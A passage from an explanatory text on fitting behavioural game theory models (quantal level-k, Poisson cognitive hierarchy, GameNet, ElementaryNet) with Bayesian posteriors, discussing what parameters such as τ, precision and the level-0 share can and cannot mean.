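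and otherwise stays put. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse value, which lets it leave a minor peak. The unknown constant $\Pr(D)$ cancels out of the ratio. After enough steps, the share of time the sampler has spent in each region approximates that region's posterior probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown ran four such chains of 220,000 steps and discarded the first 20,000 of each, which still depended on the starting point. A single model typically took about 200 hours of processor time.

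A Markov chain can stay near one peak of the posterior for a long time before it reaches another. In the 2012 study, Wright and Leyton-Brown instead used annealed importance sampling. This method draws many independent starting points from a simple distribution and moves each one through 200 intermediate distributions that approach the posterior. It then weights each end point according to the path that led to it, so that the weighted sample approximates the posterior.

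### Choosing a prior

Wright and Leyton-Brown used flat priors throughout, but a flat prior is not neutral, because its effect depends on the scale used for the parameter. A prior flat in the precision λ gives the range from 1 to 2 ten times the probability of the range from 0.1 to 0.2, while a prior flat in log λ gives the two ranges equal probability. They chose a prior flat in λ because they did not want to favour low precisions artificially.

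A flat prior on λ also has no upper limit, so its total probability is infinite. Wright and Leyton-Brown say the posterior is still well defined, but this depends on the likelihood falling at high values of λ. If a player always took the better option, the likelihood would keep rising with λ, and a flat prior would yield no usable posterior. A researcher studying such a player needs a prior that tapers off.

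One way to choose such a prior is to look at the behaviour it implies. *Application*, an online tutorial on estimating level-k models, plots how a player in a guessing game would respond at precisions from 0.01 to 2. It treats those two values as the extremes of what is plausible and uses a log-normal prior, which rules out negative values, with 95 per cent of its probability between them. Under this prior, the probability that precision exceeds 1 is about 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a flat prior from 0 to 2. The tutorial fits each player from only 16 choices, so this difference can affect the estimates, though it would hardly matter with thousands of choices.

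The tutorial also shows how to estimate a player's level, which must be a whole number. It gives each level from 1 to 5 a prior probability of 20 per cent, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the player's choices. The result might be 50 per cent for level 1 and 50 per cent for level 3, and a single best-fitting level would not show this uncertainty. The tutorial summarises each player by the average level, but the average in this example would be 2, which has a posterior probability of zero.

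### Reading the plots

A posterior over five parameters has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers usually plot the marginal distribution of each parameter, which averages over all the others. Wright and Leyton-Brown draw marginals as cumulative curves, where the height at each point is the probability that the parameter is at or below that value. The median is where the curve reaches 0.5, and a 95 per cent credible interval runs from where it reaches 0.025 to where it reaches 0.975. The curve is steep where probability is concentrated, and a level stretch between two steep ones means that the distribution has two separate peaks. Unlike a histogram, a cumulative curve requires no choice of bin width.

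Marginal plots don't show trade-offs between parameters. Suppose that 70 per cent of vendors go to the square and that nobody reasons beyond level 1. The level-k model fits exactly if 60 per cent of vendors are at level 0 and the rest make no errors. It fits equally well if all vendors are at level 1 and err 30 per cent of the time, and many combinations in between fit too. Each parameter would have a wide marginal distribution, although knowing one would determine the other. A reader who took 60 per cent from one plot and 30 per cent from the other would predict that only 58 per cent of vendors go to the square.

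Wright and Leyton-Brown encountered this problem in the real data. When they fitted the level-k model, the median share of level-0 players was 18 per cent, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 1 to 42 per cent because the model has two sources of uniform noise that cannot be distinguished from each other. They also mention unpublished checks that found few interactions between parameters, but the level-k result shows why a researcher should also plot pairs of parameters.

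### The dispute over τ

Camerer and colleagues offered 1.5 as "a good omnibus guess" for τ, and later papers often cited it as an established finding. The posteriors point to much lower values. In 2012, Wright and Leyton-Brown took 400 choices from each of nine studies and found a probability of more than 99 per cent that τ was between 0.51 and 0.59. In the 2017 version of their larger study, which used every choice from all ten experiments, the range was 0.70 to 0.76. (The preprint's introduction still prints the older range.)

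The disagreement is easier to understand if we convert $\tau$ to the share of players who take no thinking steps, which is $e^{-\tau}$ under the Poisson distribution.

| Value of τ | Where it comes from | Share at level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Recommendation by Camerer and colleagues | 22% |
| 0.51 to 0.59 | 2012 posterior, nine studies | 55–60% |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | 2017 posterior, ten studies | 47–50% |
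| 0.22 | Median for the four games with more than five actions each | 80% |

The last row shows that the estimate of τ was even lower in the larger games. Most of the games have three actions, and a game with so few cannot separate many levels of reasoning, which might have made the overall estimate too low. The result for the larger games is evidence against this, but there are only four of them. Among the individual studies, only Stahl and Wilson's from 1994 supported a value near 1.5. Its posterior median was 1.43, but the posterior had several peaks and the study had only 400 choices.

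The 2012 and 2017 ranges do not overlap, even though each contains about 99 per cent of its posterior probability and the two analyses share nine studies. The earlier analysis weighted every study equally, while in the later one the two largest studies supplied 43 per cent of the choices. The narrow intervals therefore reflect the large number of choices in each mix of games, not how far τ would move if the mix changed.

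The low values also depend on how the model handles mistakes. In Poisson cognitive hierarchy, level-0 play is the only source of noise, since all other players respond perfectly. Suppose 16 per cent of players in a three-action game choose an action that no thinking player would take. Each level-0 player has a one-in-three chance of choosing it, so matching that share requires 48 per cent of players to be at level 0. This corresponds to a τ of 0.73, even if all those choices were slips by people who had thought carefully. With τ at 1.5, the model would predict only 7 per cent.

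Camerer and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They left three games out of one dataset because including them would have pushed the common estimate of τ to zero. Choices like these may explain part of the gap between their recommendation and the posteriors. Their use of beauty contests, where they chose τ to match the average guess instead of maximising the likelihood, may also contribute.

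When Wright and Leyton-Brown used Poisson-QCH, which allows thinking players to make errors, the median τ rose to 1.12 and the level-0 share fell to 33 per cent. Both models were fitted to the same choices, so the change came entirely from the model. The posterior around 0.73 is good evidence about which value of τ to use when predicting play in similar games with Poisson cognitive hierarchy, but poor evidence that half of all people do not think about their opponents.

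*General Social Agents*, the study of simulated subjects, still used the older recommendation of τ = 1.5 for its cognitive hierarchy benchmark. It had no data from its new games with which to choose another value. Across about 1,500 of these games, the study's AI agents gave each human choice, on average, 1.48 times as much probability as the benchmark did, but only 1.22 times as much as uniform random play. Random play therefore gave each choice about 1.2 times as much probability as the benchmark did. The cognitive hierarchy model becomes random play when τ is zero, so a τ of zero would have predicted these choices better than 1.5 did.

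### Nash equilibrium with an error term

The chance of random play that Wright and Leyton-Brown added to Nash equilibrium gives the model a parameter to interpret, $\epsilon$. With $s^*_i$ as the equilibrium strategy, the prediction is:

$$\Pr(a_i \mid G, \epsilon) = (1-\epsilon)\,s^*_i(a_i) + \frac{\epsilon}{|A_i|}.$$

If equilibrium described people well, $\epsilon$ would be small. The best-fitting values were extremely high, but they could not rule out that a low value predicted almost as well. The posterior ruled this out because it was concentrated at very large values, both in the pooled data and in each of the ten studies. At those values, well over half of the model's prediction was random noise. Wright and Leyton-Brown regard this as a strong argument against using Nash equilibrium to predict how people play a game for the first time.

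A high $\epsilon$ may mean that the equilibrium part of the model is wrong, so the model does not support reading $\epsilon$ as the share of people who do not think strategically. The model treats its equilibrium players as rational, but they ignore everyone else's noise. In the vendors' game, an $\epsilon$ of 0.6 would put about 57 per cent of vendors in the square. The square would then be worth 23 cents and the side street 20, so any vendor who knew about the noise would always choose the square, but the equilibrium players still go there only two thirds of the time.

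### Predicting with the posterior

A researcher with a posterior can also use it to make predictions. Instead of inserting the single best value $\hat\theta$, one can average the model's predictions over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability:

$$\Pr(a \mid G, D) = \int \Pr(a \mid G, \theta)\,\Pr(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

In their 2012 study, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the single best value of $\theta$ predicted held-out choices better than averaging predictions over the posterior did. They do not explain why. Averaging seems more careful, since it allows for uncertainty about $\theta$.

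One likely reason is that averaging could do little to improve the predictions. When the posterior is as narrow as it was for τ, every value with appreciable probability makes nearly the same prediction. When the posterior has several peaks, as it did for QLk, averaging includes values that may predict worse than the best one. The log-likelihood of the averaged prediction is always at least as high as the average log-likelihood of the individual values, but it can be lower than that of the best value. The theoretical case for averaging also assumes that some parameter value reproduces the true process, which is doubtful for models this simple.

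Wright and Leyton-Brown used best-fitting parameter values to compare models and posteriors to examine what the parameters meant. A model's good score in the comparison therefore did not restrict what they could find in its posterior.

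## How did the best predictor of human play come to have implausible parameters?

QLk predicted held-out human choices better than any other established model, which would normally be a reason to trust its parameters. But when Wright and Leyton-Brown calculated the posterior distribution of those parameters in 2012, they found values that made little sense as a description of people. When they repeated the analysis with more data in 2017, most of the odd values changed, but one did not.

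### Two posteriors

The estimates below use the same data as the two estimates of $\tau$: 3,600 choices in 2012 and all 13,863 in Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017). Precisions are per expected cent. All values are posterior medians except the one range, which contains almost all of that parameter's probability.

| | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of level-1 players, $\lambda_1$ | 3.1 | 0.16 |
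| Precision of level-2 players, $\lambda_2$ | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Precision that level-2 players ascribe to level-1 players, $\lambda_{1(2)}$ | 0.023 to 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Larger group | Level 2 | Level 1 (42% against 26%) |

Under the 2012 values, when one of two actions is worth 10 cents more than the other, a level-1 player with a precision of 3.1 practically never picks the worse one. A level-2 player, supposedly the more sophisticated, picks the better action only 86 per cent of the time, and expects level-1 players to pick it only 56 to 58 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

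In *Beyond Equilibrium*, a talk about the work, Leyton-Brown (2012) listed three surprises in the parameters. There were more level-2 than level-1 players, although researchers usually assume that higher-level players are rarer. Level-2 players were less precise than level-1 players. Level-2 players' beliefs about level-1 players were also wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He called the parameters "counterintuitive, hard to identify".

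By 2017, two of the three surprising results had disappeared. Level-1 players were now the larger group, and level-2 players were more precise. At a gap of 10 cents, a level-1 player picks the better action 83 per cent of the time and a level-2 player more than 99 per cent. Level-2 players still underestimate level-1 players' precision, though less than before. They expect level-1 players to pick the better action 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to about a third of level-1 players' actual precision. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that the data supported this low belief especially strongly.

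They do not explain why the other two results reversed. One likely reason is that the 2012 posterior had several peaks, so a moderate change in the mix of games could move most of the probability from one peak to another. The sampling method also changed between the two analyses. The newer method seems to work when QLk is the true model. When Wright and Leyton-Brown simulated choices from a QLk model with known parameters and then estimated those parameters, the 95 per cent credible interval for each parameter contained the true value at least 93 times out of 100. This test cannot show whether QLk is an accurate model of people.

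The surplus of level-2 players had looked reliable in 2012 because several models related to QLk also produced it, which Wright and Leyton-Brown took as some support. But they had fitted all of these models to the same 3,600 choices, so the surplus could still have been a quirk of that sample.

### Heavy thinking or imitation

Wright and Leyton-Brown offer two explanations for the odd values. One is that the values accurately describe how people reason. Reasoning two steps ahead is hard, and people make more mistakes when their minds are fully occupied. In 2012 this explanation covered both level-2 players' own poor choices and their poor predictions of others. In the 2017 data level-2 players chose very well, so the explanation was narrowed to cover only their predictions. It could still be right, but the values don't test it, because it can be narrowed to fit whichever values turn up.

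The other explanation is that QLk leaves something out and that $\lambda_{1(2)}$ compensates for it. On Stahl and Wilson's looser reading, described earlier, level-2 players also allow for level-0 opponents, and a low $\lambda_{1(2)}$ approximates the effect of including them. Fitting would then produce a low value because it predicts well, even if level-2 players don't underestimate level-1 players. But a single value of $\lambda_{1(2)}$ cannot reproduce the effect of a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents in every game.

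### How a precision can imitate a mixture

Suppose that a level-2 player believes a share $w$ of opponents to be level-1 players with precision $\lambda$, and the rest to be level-0 players who choose at random. The opponent has two actions, and the better one is worth $\Delta$ cents more against random play. The level-2 player then expects the better action with probability

$$q(\Delta) = \frac{1-w}{2} + \frac{w}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}.$$

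In QLk, the level-2 player must arrive at the same expectation by thinking only of level-1 players. Solving the logit formula for the precision gives

$$\lambda_{1(2)} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{q(\Delta)}{1-q(\Delta)}.$$

If the mixture were just another way of writing a lower precision, $\Delta$ would cancel out. It does not. Take a precision of 0.2 and an even split between level-0 and level-1 opponents:

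| Payoff gap | Level-1 player picks the better action | Even mixture with random play | Precision needed to match the mixture | Prediction with precision fixed at 0.080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 55% | 52% | 0.100 | 52% |
| 10 cents | 88% | 69% | 0.080 | 69% |
| 40 cents | almost 100% | 75% | 0.027 | 96% |
| 100 cents | almost 100% | 75% | 0.011 | almost 100% |

At a gap of 10 cents, the level-1 player picks the better action 88 per cent of the time. Averaging this with the coin-tossers' 50 per cent gives 69 per cent, and a pure level-1 belief matches that rate with a precision of 0.080. A researcher whose games all had gaps of about 10 cents would estimate that precision, and it would predict held-out games of the same kind perfectly.

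At a gap of 40 cents the two models no longer match. Level-1 players now almost never err, but the coin-tossers still choose at random, so the mixture cannot rise above 75 per cent however much is at stake. Under the logit formula, the probability approaches 100 per cent as the stakes grow, for any precision above zero. The precision would have to fall to 0.027 for the logit model to predict 75 per cent at this gap. With the precision fitted at 10 cents, it predicts 96 per cent.

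A difference in beliefs matters only if it changes what the level-2 player does. Suppose the level-1 player is one of the street vendors and the level-2 player sells ice. The ice seller can wait in the square, which pays 100 cents if the vendor comes and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 85 cents elsewhere. Waiting is the better choice only if the probability that the vendor comes is above 85 per cent. When the square is worth 10 cents more to the vendor, that probability is 69 per cent in both models, and with a precision of 0.2 the ice seller waits only 4 per cent of the time. When the square is worth 40 cents more, the probability rises to 75 per cent in the mixture, and the ice seller waits 12 per cent of the time. In the imitating model it rises to 96 per cent, and the ice seller waits 90 per cent of the time.

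So a model with the wrong account of beliefs can pass a held-out test at low stakes and fail badly at high stakes. Data from many games with different gaps would reveal part of the problem, but the fitting procedure would still return a single compromise value that depends on which gaps were common. If the mix of games changed, the fitted "belief" would change too, even if the players' actual beliefs stayed the same.

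The fitted values are about the right size for this explanation. With the 2017 medians for the level shares, 57 per cent of the players below level 2 are at level 1. If those players have a precision of 0.16 and the rest play at random, a $\lambda_{1(2)}$ of 0.05 matches the mixture when the payoff gap is about 25 cents. The explanation could also account for the hundredfold discrepancy of 2012. If 40 per cent of lower-level players never err and the rest toss coins, a precision of 0.028 matches the mixture at a gap of 30 cents, which is inside the 2012 range and doesn't require any level-2 player to be wildly mistaken. These calculations assume two actions, but most of the games had three, so they show only that the explanation is feasible.

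### Twenty-nine variants

Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a better model by changing QLk's assumptions one at a time and in combination. They varied four things:

- the highest level of reasoning, originally 2;
- whether all levels share one precision or each has its own;
- whether players know the precision of those below them or can be wrong about it;
- whether players' beliefs about the levels of others follow level-k or a cognitive hierarchy.

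Combining these choices with a highest level of 1, 2 or 3 gives 17 distinct models, because the last three choices make no difference when nobody reasons beyond level 1. They added 12 more with higher levels or a Poisson distribution of levels, and scored all 29 by cross-validation.

Each score below is the power of ten by which a model beat random play at predicting held-out choices. Scores are comparable only within a column. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

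| Model | Parameters | 2012 data | 2017 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLk | 5 | 29.2 | 108.7 ± 0.6 |
| QLk with one shared precision | 4 | 28.6 | 108.0 ± 0.5 |
| QCH, levels 0 to 2 | 3 | 27.4 | 106.7 ± 0.4 |
| QCH, levels 0 to 3 | 4 | 29.5 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| Poisson-QCH | 2 | 27.7 | 110.5 ± 0.3 |
| gh-QLk3 | 7 | 30.4 | 113.5 ± 1.5 |

All three QCH models in the table assign every player the same precision, and the players know its value. On the 2017 data, the two-parameter Poisson-QCH beat the five-parameter QLk. Poisson-QCH had a median precision of 0.20 and a median $\tau$ of 1.12. Both values are plausible, since a person with that precision notices a 10-cent difference most of the time, and the average person reasons roughly one step ahead.

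QLk, which gives each level its own precision, did not predict significantly better on the 2017 data than the variant with one shared precision. The order of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ hardly mattered for prediction, which helps to explain how it could reverse between the two analyses. Researchers might have built a theory of mental effort on that order.

### Does the search confirm the imitation?

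Wright and Leyton-Brown think the low $\lambda_{1(2)}$ may have been as close as QLk could get to a cognitive hierarchy. If so, letting players be wrong about each other's precision should help a level-k model much more than a cognitive hierarchy, which already contains the mixture. To allow a check, the table uses their published scores to show the improvement, again in powers of ten, when players who share one precision can have mistaken beliefs about it.

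| Data and highest level | Improvement in level-k models | Improvement in cognitive hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, level 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2012, level 3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 2017, level 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2017, level 3 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The 2012 data fit the imitation account well, since mistaken beliefs added little once the mixture was in the model. The 2017 data fit it less well. The mixture removed more than half of the benefit of mistaken beliefs with three levels but hardly any with two, where the small difference is well within the margin of error.

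A direct comparison also gives some reason to doubt that a free belief parameter only imitates a mixture. If it did, a model with the real mixture should predict at least as well. But among models that stop at level 2 and share one precision, the level-k model with a free belief scored higher on the 2017 data (108.0) than the cognitive hierarchy with accurate beliefs (106.7). The cognitive hierarchy overtook QLk only with a third level.

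Imitation therefore probably explains only part of the low belief. People may really think that others are more careless than they are, or the parameter may be compensating for some other error, such as the assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. The search cannot separate these possibilities because it compares models only by how well they predict.

### The efficient frontier

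A model should have extra parameters only if they improve its predictions. Wright and Leyton-Brown plotted each model's score against its number of parameters. Their "efficient frontier" is the set of models that no other model outperformed with the same number of parameters or fewer. QLk is not on it, because Poisson-QCH predicts better with three fewer parameters.

Every model on the 2017 frontier with six or fewer parameters is a cognitive hierarchy whose players know each other's precision. In all but one, every player also has the same precision, and the exception was not significantly better than a single-precision model with the same number of parameters.

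The pattern changes above six parameters. The highest scorer was the seven-parameter gh-QLk3, a level-k model with three levels of reasoning, a single precision and freely fitted beliefs about that precision. (In the name, "g" stands for general beliefs, which may be wrong, and "h" for homogeneous precision.) Three of its parameters are beliefs, including what level-3 players think level-2 players believe about level-1 players. The four best predictors all had freely fitted beliefs of this kind, but their scores varied much more from one random split of the data to the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that these models are flexible enough to overfit.

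gh-QLk3 outscored Poisson-QCH by a factor of a thousand. The score is an average over held-out tenths of the data, each with about 1,400 choices, so the advantage is about half a per cent per choice. By comparison, either model gives each choice about 20 per cent more probability than random play does. Someone who needs the best possible forecast and has plenty of data may want the extra half per cent, but for most uses it is too small to justify five more parameters, three of which are hard to interpret. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend Poisson-QCH, and suggest 0.20 and 1.12 as starting values for anyone who cannot fit the model to the people they want to predict.

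Choosing models only by how well they predict would favour ones whose parameters are even harder to interpret. According to *ElementaryNet* (2025), the best predictor of human play in these games is GameNet, a neural network that Wright and Leyton-Brown developed with Jason Hartford.

The frontier also depends on the data. In 2012 Poisson-QCH scored well below QLk, and Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended the four-parameter QCH with levels 0 to 3 instead. The models with unrestricted level distributions had put many players at level 0, few at level 1 and more at level 2 and above. A Poisson distribution cannot take that shape; for example, if it puts a third of players at level 0, it must put more than a third at level 1.

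Leyton-Brown presented a repair in his talk, a distribution that sets aside an extra share $\epsilon$ of level-0 players and spreads the rest according to a Poisson distribution:

$$f(m) = \begin{cases} \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{e^{-\tau}\tau^m}{m!} & \text{if } m = 0, \\[2ex] (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{e^{-\tau}\tau^m}{m!} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This "spike-Poisson" model had three parameters. Only a six-parameter version predicted better among the cognitive hierarchies with one precision and accurate beliefs. By 2017 the plain Poisson form did as well as the QCH with levels 0 to 3, and the recommendation had moved to this simpler form. More data was probably one cause. Another may be that the later comparison held out whole games, which penalises flexible models more.

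### The third of players who do not reason about others

One surprising estimate, the share of players at level 0, stayed similar through all these changes. QLk put it at 38 per cent when Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the model to the 2012 sample. On the 2017 data the median was 32 per cent, with a credible interval from 29 to 35 per cent. Poisson-QCH gives 33 per cent. The QCH models they examined in 2017 gave different shares for levels 1, 2 and 3, and the level-0 share was almost the only estimate that was close across the models.

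Most economists expect the share of level-0 players to be near zero, and some fix it at zero before fitting anything. On that view, the high estimate is a sign of a bad model. This suspicion is reasonable for Poisson cognitive hierarchy, because its thinking players never err. But QLk and QCH allow thinking players to err, and the fitting procedure still assigns a third of the population to level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that the share might be real.

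Earlier estimates of the share of level-0 players varied widely. Stahl and Wilson found none in 1994 and 17 per cent in 1995, and a 2001 study by Ernan Haruvy and colleagues put the share between 6 and 16 per cent. The most useful comparison comes from Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski, who studied players' reasoning as well as their choices. They had people play a beauty contest in teams of two. Each player could send their teammate one message arguing for a number, and had reason to argue well because the teammate's choice might become the team's. The researchers classified the reasoning in the messages and put between 20 and 42 per cent of players at level 0. Fitting a level-k model gave 37 per cent. The classification covers only one game, but it does not depend on fitting a model, and it agrees with the estimates from QLk and QCH.

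The messages also showed that level-0 players did not choose uniformly at random. *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) therefore replaced random play with simple rules that involve no beliefs about the opponent. Its level-0 players may favour the action with the highest possible payoff, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, the one that could lead to the fairest outcome, or the one with the highest payoff if both players choose it. The best combination of these four rules improved predictions considerably, and adding graded versions of the rules improved them further.

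The level-0 share grew as the level-0 rule improved. Its median was 32 per cent with random level-0 play, 37 per cent with the four simple rules, and 58 per cent when the graded versions were added. If the large share had only been absorbing the errors of a crude rule, a better rule should have made it smaller. Wright and Leyton-Brown call the increase strong evidence that non-strategic behaviour is important, and they reject the common view that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds.

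The increase can also be read less favourably, because a richer level-0 rule can describe more kinds of behaviour, including some that a simpler model would have credited to level-1 players. For example, someone who picks the action with the highest possible payoff may be hoping for the best without thinking about the opponent, or may have thought about the opponent and made the same choice. The richer rule also changes what "level 0" means. A level-0 player who looks for the fairest outcome has studied both players' payoffs, and Wright and Leyton-Brown warn that "nonstrategic" does not mean thoughtless. The figure of one third has held up well against changes to the upper levels of the model, but it depends heavily on what level 0 includes.

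## What else can separate a parameter from its intended meaning?

The low belief parameter in QLk probably reflected, at least in part, opponents that the model leaves out. A parameter can also lose its intended meaning in a model that leaves nothing out, if the data cannot separate its effect from that of another parameter.

### Two parameters that do the same work

In the level-k model, random choices can come from level-0 players or from errors. Take a game with three actions, one of which is the best response, and suppose that every player is at level 0 or level 1. If 30 per cent are at level 0 and the rest never err, the level-0 players put 10 per cent of all choices on each action and the level-1 players add 70 per cent to the best one, so the split is 80/10/10. If instead everyone is at level 1 and errs 20 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly over the two worse actions,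 the split is also 80/10/10.

The fit is just as good for any level-0 share $\alpha_0$ and error rate $\epsilon_1$ that satisfy

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0)\,\epsilon_1 = 0.2,$$

where the left side is the share of choices that miss the best response. A level-0 share of 15 per cent with an error rate of about 12 per cent would do. Neither parameter is identifiable from such data, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal its value.

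Wright and Leyton-Brown attribute the wide interval around their level-k model's level-0 share to this trade-off, and say there is no way to tell the two kinds of noise apart. Strictly, this holds only when all the games have the same number of actions. With two actions, the first population would split 85/15 and the second 80/20. With ten, the best action would get 73 per cent of choices from the first population and still 80 per cent from the second. But most of their games had three actions, so few could reveal the difference. The difference would also be weak evidence, because it depends on people erring at exactly the same rate however many actions they face, and there is little reason to believe they do.

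Varying the stakes works better if players make fewer errors when errors cost them more money. In QLk, a level-1 player almost always picks the better of two actions when it pays 50 cents more, while a level-0 player picks it only half the time. Games with large payoff gaps therefore make level-0 players easier to identify, and QLk's interval for their share was much narrower. That precision depends on assuming that players who think stop making mistakes when the stakes are high. A thinking player who misreads the payoff table one time in ten, whatever the stakes, would raise QLk's estimate of the level-0 share.

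Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can similarly explain the same behaviour. A vendor who avoids the square may expect a crowd there or may dislike crowds.

### A precision without a unit

λ depends on the unit of payoff, so to interpret it, a researcher must know what a point was worth to the player. In the ten studies that Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled, the value of a point ranged from 1 to 10 cents.

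Even the value of a point can be ambiguous. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) had each participant play 20 games and paid a bonus of one cent per point for one game picked at random. If participants treated each game as the one that counted, a precision of 0.2 per point would be 0.2 for each cent. If they allowed for the 1-in-20 chance of payment, it would be 4 for each expected cent. The choices are the same in both cases, so deciding between the two figures requires an assumption about how participants thought about the random payment.

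*ElementaryNet*, the neural-network study mentioned above, avoids the problem by rescaling the payoffs in each game to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This removes differences in scale caused by payment rules and three decades of inflation, but it also makes a player's sensitivity depend on outcomes that may hardly matter. For example, raising one very large payoff shrinks the differences between all the other payoffs in that game after rescaling. A fixed λ then predicts more random choices between actions whose original payoffs stayed the same.

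An AI agent usually receives no payment to convert. Suppose that an agent chooses the square 73 per cent of the time whether the prompt makes the two places worth 25 and 20 points or 250 and 200 points. The fitted precision is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, though the agent behaves identically. Foster's tenfold increase in prizes hardly changed any language model's choices, so if a logit model were fitted separately at each prize size, the precision would fall to roughly a tenth.

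A researcher can still compare the precisions of two agents that answered the same prompts. Across studies, it is safer to compare the behaviour that the precisions imply, such as how often each agent picks the better of two actions whose payoffs differ by a quarter of the game's payoff range.

### A level 0 that can reason

Sometimes one part of a model is flexible enough to do what another part is meant to do. GameNet, the neural network that predicts human play so well, has "feature layers" that learn a level-0 rule from data and later layers that add players who respond to that rule and to one another. The levels can be read as steps of reasoning only if all reasoning about other players happens in the later layers.

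*ElementaryNet* proves that the feature layers can do such reasoning on their own. The proof sets the weights by hand so that the network predicts the choice of an opponent who goes for the highest possible payoff, and then responds to that prediction. In the street vendor example, the first layer finds the most the other vendor could earn in each place, which is 40 cents in the square and 20 in the side street. The second layer marks the square as the other vendor's likely choice. The third keeps only what our vendor would earn if the other were in the square, which is 10 cents in the square and 20 in the side street. The output is a strong preference for the side street, which a researcher relying on the model's labels would call non-strategic behaviour.

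The theorem establishes what the feature layers could compute, but they may learn something different in training. Some indirect evidence suggests that they do learn to reason. GameNet trained with no levels above the feature layers predicted about as well as a five-parameter cognitive hierarchy whose players reason about each other.

ElementaryNet prevents this by discarding information early. Every outcome of a two-player game has two payoffs, and the network first merges them into one number. One version uses four fixed rules, which give the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference. Another version learns how to weight the two payoffs. Each resulting table of numbers then goes to a separate neural network, which can be of any complexity, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the networks' outputs.

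To respond to an opponent, a player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict their choice and its own payoffs to pick the best reply. A merged table cannot supply both. If it contains sums, for example, an outcome worth 10 cents to the player and 40 to the opponent looks the same as one worth 40 and 10. Averaging cannot recover the separate payoffs, because each network has already turned its table into choice probabilities.

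The paper proves that ElementaryNet cannot act as a quantal best response to any minimally sensible prediction of the opponent's behaviour. A prediction is minimally sensible if it gives the highest probability to any action that beats all others by a wide enough margin, whatever anyone else does. A related result shows that ElementaryNet must either ignore the opponent's payoffs or choose some terrible actions with at least a fixed probability, however low their payoffs are.

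The researchers then tested both networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from twelve studies, using 250 random splits into training, validation and test games. With no higher levels, ElementaryNet predicted very badly, scoring worse than the two-parameter Poisson-QCH. With one level of quantal responders on top, its score was statistically indistinguishable from GameNet's.

These two models predict held-out data equally well, but only ElementaryNet's levels have a guaranteed meaning. ElementaryNet predicts poorly without them, which indicates that the data contain strategic reasoning that a non-strategic rule of this kind cannot imitate. The experiment provides less evidence about how many steps of reasoning people take, since adding a second or third level made ElementaryNet's predictions substantially worse, possibly through overfitting.

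A model with too simple a level-0 rule can have the reverse problem. When Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced random level-0 play with four simple rules in their 2016 study, the estimated level-0 share hardly changed, but about a fifth of the population shifted from levels above 3 to level 1. They suggest that the high-level players in the original model had been standing in for a better level-0 rule. A reader of the original estimates would have concluded that many people reason four or more steps ahead.

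### One precision for every game

Models usually fit a single precision, λ, to every game in the data, as though a player were equally careful in all of them. Suppose a player's λ, with payoffs measured in cents, is 0.3 in easy games and 0.05 in hard ones. When the better action pays 10 cents more, the player picks it 95% of the time in easy games and 62% in hard ones. If half the games are easy, the fitted λ is about 0.13. If nine in ten are easy, it is about 0.24. Neither value matches the player's λ in any game, and the two differ only because the researcher chose a different mix of games.

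Zhu and colleagues had enough data to look for such variation. They randomly generated 1,208 two-player games with two actions per player, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each game looks different to each player, so this gave them 2,416 decision problems, about 17 times the number of games in the ten-study dataset. They scored models by "completeness", a scale on which random play scores 0 per cent and a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoff table scores 100 per cent.

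Nash equilibrium was 24 per cent complete. A model with one step of reasoning, quantal errors and risk aversion reached 82 per cent with the same parameter values in every game. Neural networks then set the parameter values for each game from its payoff table. A model that kept every player at level 2, but let players' precision and their beliefs about the opponent's precision vary between games, reached 96 per cent. Letting the mix of levels vary too added only one percentage point. Variation in players' own precision mattered more than variation in their beliefs about the opponent's.

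The score alone cannot establish that people are more precise in some games than in others. With two actions, a precision that varies freely can match any split of choices as long as the model assigns the higher expected payoff to the action people chose more often. If beliefs vary as well, the model can often reverse that ranking. The neural networks had to predict the parameters for games they had not seen, so they learned something systematic about the payoff tables. But the quantity labelled "precision" might be a general correction for the model's mistakes.

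Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for evidence other than choices. They built an index of a game's complexity from features associated with low precision, such as how many steps of reasoning lead to the equilibrium, how hard it is to compare actions, and how unequal the payoffs are. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, with a correlation of 0.21. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people, the correlation was 0.23. Participants also reported being less certain that they had chosen well when games were more complex, with a correlation of 0.24 between complexity and uncertainty.

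This is better evidence for the name "precision" than the jump from 82 to 96 per cent, because response times and reported uncertainty were not used in the fitting. The correlations are weak, though, each corresponding to only 4 to 6 per cent of the variation between games. Both measures are noisy, which lowers the correlations, but influences other than difficulty could also explain much of the remaining variation.

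Depth of reasoning may also vary, even within a single game. Friedman (2019) found that people in different roles had different biases in their beliefs, although everyone had seen and played the same games. He estimated higher strategic sophistication for the player whose own payoffs were more asymmetric. A level estimated from one role would then be a poor guide to how the same person reasons in the other.

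### Models that can fit almost anything

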